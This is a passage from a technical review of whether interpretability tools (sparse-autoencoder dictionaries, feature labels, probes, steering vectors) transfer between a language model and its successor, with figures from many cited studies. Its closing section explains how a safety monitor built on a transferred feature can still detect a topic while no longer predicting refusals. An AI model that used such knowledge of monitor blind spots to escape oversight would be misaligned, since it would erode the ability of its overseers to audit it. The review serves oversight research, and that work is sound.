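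The low percentage is weak evidence about whether models share features, because a feature need not correspond to any single neuron. Suppose one model has a neuron for French, while another spreads French and 99 unrelated features of equal strength evenly over 100 neurons. Each of those 100 neurons then correlates with French at only 0.1. Both models represent French, but a search for matching neurons would miss it. The 1.3 per cent is better read as a minimum, because it counts only neurons where the models learned the same feature and also happened to represent it in a single neuron.

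### Matching latents between dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to remove this obstacle. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries from eight pairs of models. For each latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly on the same text. This avoids the rotation problem because it compares when latents fire and ignores their directions, but it requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

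Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This left between 10 and 30 per cent of the pairs, typically 20 per cent.

They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged the same way in both models, for example whether "king" and "queen" are close together in one model if they are close in the other. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate best, so it allows for stretching as well as rotation. RSA is stricter and correlates the distances between latents. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, while the RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

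Groups of latents with related meanings often scored high on SVCCA, a measure of similarity. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion-related latents scored 0.83, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Pairs related to country names scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but 0.39 in a pair of Gemma models, where shuffled pairs scored that high about 7 per cent of the time.

The 0.70 measures how similarly the two models arrange the minority of latents that survived the filters, not the share of features they have in common. The filters also kept pairs that already looked alike. Failing them does not show that a latent is unique to one model, because a latent for commas would fail even with a perfect counterpart. The samples were also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice, too seldom for a useful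 correlation. The match is better than that of random pairings, but this comparison does not show what score two models with exactly the same features would get.

### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also ignore individual features and test whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. One common measure lists the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model, then averages the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Rotating the activations leaves distances unchanged, so the measure needs no map between the models. The two clock networks described earlier would still score as dissimilar. In a network with steps of 30 degrees, the nearest hours to 3 are 2 and 4. With steps of 150 degrees, they are 8 and 10, so the overlap is zero.

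*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many tasks. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this bias grows with size.

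The argument about tasks applies to the clock networks, which were trained on only one. Training a network to also judge whether two hours are close together could push it toward 30-degree steps. The variation that Chughtai and colleagues found among small networks may therefore be smaller among language models, which have to predict every kind of text.

Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn which observations occur together, and show that the best such network measures the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, as

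log [P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If cats and sofas occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one picture and one word, the probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so both networks learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations are not one-to-one. A photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption describes everything in a photograph.

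Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement between the models.

### What the critics found

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several popular similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the main directions of variation. It gives about 0.5 for two sets of random noise if each activation has as many entries as there are inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other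 and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so chance alone raises their best score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that each caption goes with the wrong image, and repeat the analysis many times. They choose a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, then rescale the real score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With τ at 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, so they propose that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

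Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even that much for images and text in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used 1,024 captioned images and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, roughly the closest 1 per cent. With so few candidates, two models may agree on a neighbour because there is no closer match. Given millions more pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though it held steady when they compared the closest 1 per cent instead. Images and text therefore share broad categories but not fine detail, and the neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction were of the broad kind.

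This finding is mostly about images and text, which contain different information. But a successor language model reads much the same kind of data as its predecessor, and Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same type kept much more of their overlap as the collection grew. On captions of photographs, six language models from different families ordered the similarities within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

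Those figures were a benchmark for the image–text comparison, and they leave many questions about language models unanswered. The captions described photographs of objects, so they could not show whether the models also represent code, legal reasoning or a user's intentions in similar ways. A feature that is active on one text in 100,000 hardly affects the overall pattern of distances, so two models could differ in thousands of rare features and still score very high. The measure also cannot show whether one model's direction for a given property has a counterpart in the other.

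*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting verdicts to different standards of agreement. The convergence claim concerns agreement by the strictest standard, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is close to the weakest. Reusing a feature label requires something stricter than shared neighbours, which brings the question back to dictionaries.

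### The same model, two dictionaries

Matching dictionaries has its own problem, even within a single model, because a sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets those starting weights.

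Both dictionaries use the same coordinates, so their directions can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They found that 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent of the 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B.

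Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest match in a second dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

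They also found that published dictionaries can be easier to match when they share a seed. Another group had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind had all started from the same seed. Part of that success probably came from the shared starting point.

### What a 25 per cent match means

Suppose a team has dictionaries of 1,000 latents each for an old model and its successor, and finds counterparts in the new dictionary for 250 of the old latents. Three-quarters of the features would appear to have changed.

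The team then trains a second dictionary on the old model with a new seed, and only 300 of its latents match the first dictionary's. Both dictionaries come from the same model, so about 300 matches is the best the team could expect even from two identical models. The successor had 250 matches, or 83 per cent of that baseline. If the two seeds had matched on 800 latents, 250 would be only 31 per cent of the baseline, and most of the mismatch would reflect a difference between the models.

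Chance matches matter too. If 200 latents would find a partner even in a dictionary with no real relation to the first, the useful range runs from 200 to 300, and 250 is only halfway up. With m for the match between models, s for the match between seeds and c for the match by chance, the adjusted figure is

(m − c) / (s − c)

This is a rough estimate of the share of features the models have in common, because the latents that match between models may not be the ones that recur between seeds. But it is more informative than the raw 25 per cent, which is compatible with almost any conclusion.

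All three numbers have to come from the same matching rule. Lan and colleagues kept roughly 20 per cent of pairs using correlated activations and a keyword filter, while Paulo and Belrose found 30 per cent between seeds using cosine similarity, which is meaningless between models with different coordinates. Comparing these figures therefore can't show that two models differ only slightly more than two seeds. The rule matters even within one model. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with any partner above 0.7 and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose used.

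### Why two dictionaries of one model differ

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, and used a smaller model and dictionary than the Llama experiment, so the 75 per cent does not contradict the earlier figure of 30 per cent.

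Removing the unstable latents does little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, but this degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. The unstable latents responded mostly to surface details such as fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, against 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often concerned phrases, grammar and meaning.

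The unstable latents seldom recurred individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries therefore have no latents in common.

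Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect on purpose in an artificial dataset with known features. Features with their own direction reappeared in nearly every run, while those confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that being confined to a shared plane is enough to make a feature unstable, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

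Some of the structure in real models may not consist of separate directions. Lan and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange features for the months in a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the dictionaries tiled it with latents that each fired on one arc. Two dictionaries could split the same circle into different arcs and have no latents in common. How common this is remains uncertain, and the tiling disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre.

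In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability that are visible in a single dictionary. They found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to be stable. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions. Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, they could identify the stable one 82 per cent of the time from how close each latent was to its ten nearest neighbours. Using how often each latent fired, they could do so 61 per cent of the time, and using six simple statistics together, 87 per cent.

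One explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Another is that a crowded region always offers some direction that passes the 0.7 threshold, whether or not it is the same feature. Lim and colleagues have good evidence against the second explanation. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match hardly correlated. Their result is harder to reconcile with the idea that instability comes from a free choice of axes in a tightly confined space. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 still spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. That leaves plenty of room for the unstable latents to be isolated.

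More training data removes some of the mismatch between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents matched under the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a dictionary's latents would appear again in another dictionary.

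More training data makes dictionaries agree only up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will converge on the same latents if several conditions hold, including that the training objective has a single best set of features. If several sets are equally good, extra data does not favour any of them. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

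### Is the disagreement in the models or in the tool?

Differences between two dictionaries trained on the same model come from the dictionary method. With 30 per cent agreement between seeds, the method alone can account for most of the mismatch that a comparison between models would show. Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the older design, which penalises total activation strength, had almost no unstable latents, but its explained variance was 83 per cent instead of 89. The number of latents allowed to fire at once (k) can also have a large effect. Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of latents were stable at k = 64 but only 3 per cent at k = 256, where most latents had almost stopped firing.

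Results from joint training also support this. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models. Its latents correlated across the models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate dictionaries matched after training, although joint training rewards such agreement.

None of this proves that the models have the same features, because an unreliable tool hides real differences as well as real similarities. Latents that recur from seed to seed are a better place to look, since they seem to reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of latents that recurred fell sharply. Many automatic labels still scored well on the untrained network, so a high score doesn't show that a latent reflects something learned.

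Language models probably overlap extensively in their common features. They order similar texts in nearly the same way, and the latents that fire often and matter most for prediction are mostly the ones that dictionaries find repeatedly. There is much less evidence about rare features. They barely affect comparisons of whole representations, fire too seldom to be matched in small samples, and are over-represented among the latents that change with the seed. If a dangerous behaviour depends on a feature that is active in one conversation in a million, failing to find its counterpart in the next model could mean either that the feature is gone or that the new dictionary missed it.

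## Can an existing dictionary and its labels be attached to a new model?

Two dictionaries trained separately often differ even when they describe the same model, so matching an old dictionary to a new one is unreliable. Researchers can avoid this problem by connecting the new model's activations to the dictionary they already have instead of training a second one independently. If the connection is good, each latent keeps its number and its label.

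The methods differ mainly in how much researchers have to train for each new model, from a single rotation to an encoder and decoder as large as a new dictionary's.

### Stitching a dictionary onto a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected pairs of models in which the second was larger. They picked a layer in the smaller model, found the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated best with it, and ran both models on the same text. Write x for the old model's activation at a token and y for the new model's. They fitted two affine maps, each with a matrix and an offset:

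up(x) = Ux + u

down(y) = Vy + v

The first map predicts the new model's activation from the old one's, and the second does the reverse. Training minimises the sum of four mean squared errors:

‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + α‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + α‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

The first two terms reward accurate predictions, and the other two reward maps that undo each other. Chen and colleagues weighted all four equally (α = 1).

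To use the old dictionary on the new model, they move y down into the old model's space, apply the dictionary there, and move the reconstruction back up. Apart from the ReLU, every step is affine, so the whole chain collapses into one new dictionary. If the old dictionary is z = ReLU(Ex + c) and x̂ = Dz + b, with the subtraction of b now folded into c, the converted one is

z = ReLU(EVy + Ev + c)

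ŷ = UDz + Ub + u

Latent 4,512 of the old dictionary becomes latent 4,512 of the new one and keeps its label. If the new model is just a rotated copy of the old one, then U = R and V = Rᵀ, which is the exact conversion given earlier for a known rotation. Stitching also allows for stretching and a change of size.

Suppose the successor to the two-entry layer has three entries, with code in the first, French with its sign reversed in the second, and legal language, which the old model did not represent, in the third. The down map takes (p, q, r) to (−q, p), and the up map takes (p, q) to (q, −p, 0). The French programming tutorial has the activation (1, −3, 0) in the new model. The converted dictionary correctly gives French at 3 and code at 1, and reconstructs the activation perfectly. A French contract might have the activation (0, −3, 2). The dictionary still gives French at 3, but its reconstruction,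 (0, −3, 0), loses the legal part, and explained variance, measured against a baseline of zero, is 69 per cent.

Real conversions lost more than that. Explained variance fell from 83 per cent on the old model to 48 per cent on the new one between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, from 89 to 61 per cent between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and from 79 to 58 per cent between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the limit in the example, since a converted dictionary has no more independent directions than the smaller model's activations have entries. The maps were also imperfect. When Gemma 2 2B processed a text up to the chosen layer and the 9B model completed the prediction from the mapped activations, the prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone.

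A converted dictionary that fits the new model poorly can still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues continued training the converted dictionary on Pythia-160M, and it reached an explained variance of about 90 per cent with 30 to 50 per cent less computing than a dictionary that started from random weights. That comparison counts the computing used to fit the maps, about 1 per cent of a full training run, but not the computing used to train the old dictionary, which was more than the method saved. The method therefore saves computing only for a team that already has a dictionary for the predecessor. The saving also shrinks as training goes on. In approximate fits, the error was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.14 from the converted start and −0.16 from random weights, so the dictionary that started from random weights gradually catches up. Latents also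 change during the extra training, though less than from a random start, so the old labels need checking again.

In all three pairs, the two models came from one family and used the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and the largest model had nine billion parameters. The successor to a frontier model is likely to have different training data and may also have a different tokenizer, in which case x and y could no longer be paired token by token.

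### Moving probes and steering vectors

The same maps can move a single direction, which is easier than moving a dictionary of thousands. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks and applied them unchanged to mapped activations from Pythia-160M. A probe that read the whole activation did about as well as one trained on the larger model. Probes that read only a few latents from the converted dictionary beat chance on most tasks but did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same latents brought them close to full accuracy, so the latents still contained the information but the old thresholds and weights no longer fit.

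Steering results were more erratic. The researchers computed vectors that make the 2B Gemma 2 model answer in a chosen European language, then transferred them to the 9B model. With the transferred German vector, 83 per cent of answers were in German, against 85 per cent with a vector computed on the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent. Most languages transferred either well or hardly at all, and those common in web text did better. The comparison is not always a fair test of transfer, because some of the 9B model's own vectors barely worked. Its own French vector produced French 9 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the transferred one.

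Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the markers separating turns in a chat are the cause. They computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, where the markers appear, but fitted the maps on ordinary web text, which has no such markers. If they are right, maps for an assistant model should be fitted on chat transcripts as well as web text, since much of the behaviour that safety researchers care about occurs in chats.

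### Rotating a new model onto a labelled dictionary

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, used one labelled dictionary, made for Gemma 2 2B, as a fixed reference and looked for each of its latents in other models, without training new dictionaries for them. They ran 500,000 passages through Gemma and the new model and recorded the strongest activation of every latent and every neuron in each passage. They then computed the rotation or reflection that best lines up the two sets of records. Comparing whole passages avoids mismatches between tokenizers, but the records don't show which word activated a latent.

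The rotation gives every reference latent a direction in the new model. The latent for chess, for instance, pointed to neurons in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to chess moves or to reviews of chess software. To measure accuracy, Puri and colleagues took 100 random latents and ranked new passages by how well they matched each latent's mapped direction. The ranking placed a passage that activates the latent above one that doesn't 81 to 86 per cent of the time across GPT-2, Ministral 8B and several Qwen and Llama models. Average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked passages are correct, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 by chance. A researcher who read the top of such a list would still find many passages unrelated to the label.

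The method did much better in a search for 454 known neurons in one layer of Llama, nearly always ranking the right one first. In this test, each query was an average over many texts written about the concept, and the researchers had already excluded neurons whose descriptions proved unreliable. Results from steering with mapped directions varied. On a scale from 0 (the unsteered model's rate of mentioning a concept) to 100 (every output mentions it), GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B reached about 24, and Llama reached 85 when the researchers steered several layers at once.

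A rotation is therefore good enough for finding candidates to examine with very little work, but it is a weak basis for reading activations in detail.

### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues published SharedSAE in September 2026 to get closer to the quality of a dictionary made for one model. They trained a single set of 32,768 latents on four base models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is supposed to mean the same thing in all four.

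The models' activations must first be made comparable, because tokenizers can split the same text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". The alignment program reads the four token sequences in parallel and extends whichever stretch of text is shortest until all four contain the same text. It then records each model's activation at the last token of the stretch. About 93 per cent of stretches were a single token in every model. The rare failures were mostly very long numbers and passages in scripts such as Khmer, which some tokenizers split into fragments of characters.

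The system then selects which latents may be active by combining their strengths across the models. Simply adding the strengths would give most of the influence to the model with the largest numbers. Suppose one model gives three latents the strengths (300, 400, 0), another gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), and two latents may be active. The sum is (300, 400.6, 0.8), so the first model's strengths determine the selection. Ognev and colleagues first divide each list by its vector length, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The sum is then (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second and third latents are selected. Each model keeps its original strengths for those two. The real system selects 128 latents, and without this correction Gemma had 93 per cent of the influence on the selection.

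Two more rules make the latents usable with one model at a time. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the latents. Each decoder must also reconstruct its own model's activation from the other models' latent strengths, which pushes each latent to have the same role in every model. When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries.

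The typical correlation between a shared latent's activity in two models was 0.79. For comparison, when the researchers matched latents between two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, the correlation was 0.77. The shared dictionary's training rewards agreement, but such a high correlation would still be very unlikely if the four models represented mostly different things.

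To attach a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues keep the original encoders and decoders unchanged and train a new pair. The original models jointly determine which latents should be active at each position, but half of the time the selection comes from the new model alone. The table gives each attached model's explained variance as a share of a dedicated dictionary's.

| Attached model | Relation to the four original models | Share of a dedicated dictionary's explained variance |
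|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out while the other three were trained | 97.9% on average |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned version of one of them | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Ordinary architecture, another developer | 101.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a cheaper way of drawing on earlier tokens | 97.2% |

The new model has to be trained to choose latents. When the original models made every choice during training, the hybrid model reached less than half of the dedicated figure once it had to choose without them. The dedicated figure comes from dictionaries that had the same short training. Ognev and colleagues also trained dictionaries for the four original models until further training brought no improvement, and the held-out models reach about 94 to 96 per cent when measured against those.

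The researchers also tried a rotation or other linear map, in the style of Puri and colleagues, on their own dictionary. The better version reached 69 per cent of the dedicated figure for Gemma and 67 per cent for the hybrid. The extra training clearly improves accuracy but removes much of the saving. For a model with 2,048-entry activations, the new encoder and decoder have about 134 million weights, as many as a new dictionary of the same size. A team that attaches the dictionary to a successor model this way keeps the labels and any analysis that refers to latents by number, but still has to do the training.

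Ognev and colleagues scored the labels of 100 latents for clarity, a measure of how specific and unambiguous a label is when tested on one model. Only 10.6 per cent of the label–model pairs scored at least 0.9. Separate dictionaries did no better, at 4.1 to 10.2 per cent, so sharing a dictionary does not explain the low scores. Labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four, which suggests that a clear label usually stays fairly clear after transfer. In a separate test, the researchers labelled 90 latents once for each model, using that model's own examples. The four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. But the researchers had chosen latents that already behaved alike in the four models, so this rate does not apply to the whole dictionary.

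All of these models have about one to two billion parameters, and the text came from English educational web pages. The instruction-tuned Llama is the closest case to a real successor, and it attached without any loss, but it is only one small model. Frontier models may have many latents that would be useless in any model of this size.

### A common space for many tools

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, published in August, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) share the space on which a dictionary is built, rather than the dictionary itself. This space, the Universal Activation Bus, has 3,072 coordinates, and activations from every connected model can be translated into it. Each model has its own pair of adapters, two matrices that move activations into the space and back out. Activations from all models also pass through the same two small networks. Before this step, the researchers rescale each model's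 activations so that no entry dominates because of its size.

They trained the space on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, with three goals. Mapping a model's activation into the space and back must recover the activation, another model must be able to reconstruct its own activation from the same point in the space, and activations for the same text must land close together while those for different texts stay apart. Then they froze everything and attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters. The adapters learned to map each text to the average of its positions from the first four models.

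Joining a model to the shared space takes little data. With 10,000 matched text positions, a search among 3,600 candidates in that space paired OLMo's activation with another model's activation for the same text 99.6 per cent of the time. The figure was about 89 per cent with 3,000 positions, and hardly improved with 100,000. An adapter pair for a model with 2,048-entry activations has 12.6 million weights, less than a tenth of the number SharedSAE trains.

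Kim and colleagues then tested three kinds of tool on OLMo without retraining them. Probes for nine properties, such as toxicity, refusal and mathematical content, transferred best. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.966 on the four original models and 0.959 on OLMo. The bias probe fell the most, from at least 0.956 to 0.853.

The researchers then trained a single dictionary in the shared space. On the same text, any two models had about 24 of their 32 active latents in common, and pairs that included OLMo overlapped as much as the others. The shared dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than dictionaries made for individual models. Replacing OLMo's activations with its reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for a dictionary made for OLMo. For Qwen3, the increases were 0.35 and 0.06. Kim and colleagues report that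 the shared dictionary retains 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit of a dedicated one, but they measure that benefit against a model whose activations have been wiped out, and almost any reconstruction would score well on that measure.

The third tool was a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. It was made for Qwen2.5-7B, so the researchers first translated other models' activations into that model's space. They then trained a classifier to tell from the descriptions which of the nine kinds of text the model had been reading. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself, 88 to 94 per cent for the original four models and 85 per cent for OLMo. Nearly all of OLMo's extra errors were on texts about sentiment, of which the classifier recognised only 6 per cent. A probe in the shared space could still detect sentiment well from OLMo's activations,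 so the information was lost between that space and the written description. The other descriptions were fine, so a user would have seen no sign of the problem in the output.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) takes a similar approach with a verbaliser designed to serve several models. It needs a new adapter for every model and every layer. It is also weak at recovering specific facts or the gist of a passage from a single activation, which are two of the things an auditor would most like to know.

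### The models that could not join

The Universal Activation Bus results cover only models that passed a screening test. Before training anything, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 text positions, then used it to pick the matching text out of 4,096 possibilities. Every candidate scored either above 90 per cent or below 5 per cent.

Of the nine candidates in the published table, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Falcon3-3B and OLMo-2-7B scored 98.6 to 99.6 per cent. The other five, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, scored 0.1 to 4.7 per cent, and the researchers left them out. The models divided the same way when the researchers used Qwen instead of Llama as the reference.

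It is unclear why these five models failed. Results from related models cast doubt on the explanation that the five represent text differently. A smaller Gemma 3 model was one of the four that shared a dictionary in Ognev and colleagues' work, and Ministral 8B, from the developer of Mistral-7B, was among the best matches for Puri and colleagues' reference dictionary. However, those studies used other model sizes, layers and kinds of map. A few entries with extreme values could also spoil a linear fit between models that otherwise have much in common. Nobody has yet run all the methods on these five models, which would show whether the models or the maps caused the failures.

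The outlook for a developer's own successor model is better than five failures in nine would suggest. Kim and colleagues attached ten more models, all from families already in the system, and every one could be matched with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. One was SmolLM3-3B, from the generation after SmolLM2, which kept 98 per cent of the variance in its activations when they were mapped into the shared space and back. Larger models kept less, with 73 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 59 per cent for Qwen3-14B, probably in part because their activations have more entries than the shared space has coordinates. A team could build a wider space, but it would have to do so before knowing how large future models would be.

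A map can therefore get a near-perfect matching score while losing 41 per cent of the variance. It only has to preserve enough information to tell a text apart from a few thousand others, so a rare or subtle property of the text may be lost.

### When the new model has to run on a mapped activation

Reading a mapped activation is easier than running a model on it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether Pythia-410M could use Pythia-160M's intermediate results to answer questions that require combining several facts. Their linear map was excellent by ordinary measures, and the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real ones.

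Without intervention, the larger model included the right answer in 8.8 per cent of its replies. Adding a small amount of the mapped activation made no reliable difference. Replacing the model's own activations with the mapped ones reduced this to 0.3 per cent. The mapped activations were too short, with a typical length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting their length raised the figure only to 0.8 per cent. Mapped activations from a different question did about equally badly. The model performed normally when the researchers reinserted its own activations through the same procedure, so the procedure did not cause the drop.

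High similarity can hide an error of this kind when most of an activation is the same for every input. Suppose the first entry is always 10 and the second is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If the true activation is (10, 1) and the map produces (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though the map has changed "yes" to "no".

The experiment covers one pair of small models, one layer and a task that the larger model could hardly do. Kim and colleagues had more success with an easier test, in which they replaced only the receiving model's activation at the last position and had it predict the next token. Its prediction was the same as without the replacement 72 to 88 per cent of the time, while the two models on their own agreed 59 to 67 per cent of the time. The mapped activation evidently carried usable information, but the receiving model could also use its own activations from the earlier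 text.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that one model could produce text from another's activations through a linear map only at the very top of the network. It fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths, using about 1.55 million pairs of tokens from exam questions. Kim and colleagues matched texts easily halfway up, so the middle layers do have something in common, though not enough for a linear map to support fluent output. Activations in the top layer are also the closest to a prediction of the next word. Two competent models mostly predict the same next word, so a good map there is weak evidence that they reach that prediction in the same way.

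### What a transferred label describes

A label is based on texts on which the latent is active, so it describes what activates the latent but not how the model uses it. This limitation exists even in the original model, but it matters more after a transfer because the new model may respond to the same texts and use the information differently.

Ognev and colleagues scored labels on how well they fitted a latent's activity and on whether changing the latent's strength changed the model's output in the way the label would suggest. Between models, the activity scores had correlations of about 0.92, while the output scores had a correlation of only 0.37. A different pair of tests gave correlations of 0.52 for what activates a latent and 0.48 for its effect on the output.

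The researchers also strengthened each of 280 latents and listed the 30 tokens that became more likely in each model. The lists for two models typically overlapped by 0.19, where 1 would mean identical lists, while lists for unrelated latents had no overlap. This score understates the agreement because models can express the same idea in different words. For example, a latent for rock layers made "sedimentary" more likely in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent more likely in Qwen. Steering with that latent moved all four models towards geology. Latents for the names of months did not move any of the models towards that topic, however strongly they were applied, even though their labels accurately described when they fire.

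A transferred label is therefore reasonable evidence of what the new model detects in a text, provided the label was clear to begin with and someone has tested it on the new model, but it is poor evidence of how the model will behave. Suppose a latent labelled "requests for illegal drugs" triggers refusals in the old model. In the successor, the latent may fire on the same requests while refusals depend on something else. A monitor based on that latent would still identify the topic correctly but would no longer predict refusals. To learn whether the latent still affects refusals, researchers have to ablate it or steer with it in the successor and see what changes.

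## Do circuits carry over when features do?

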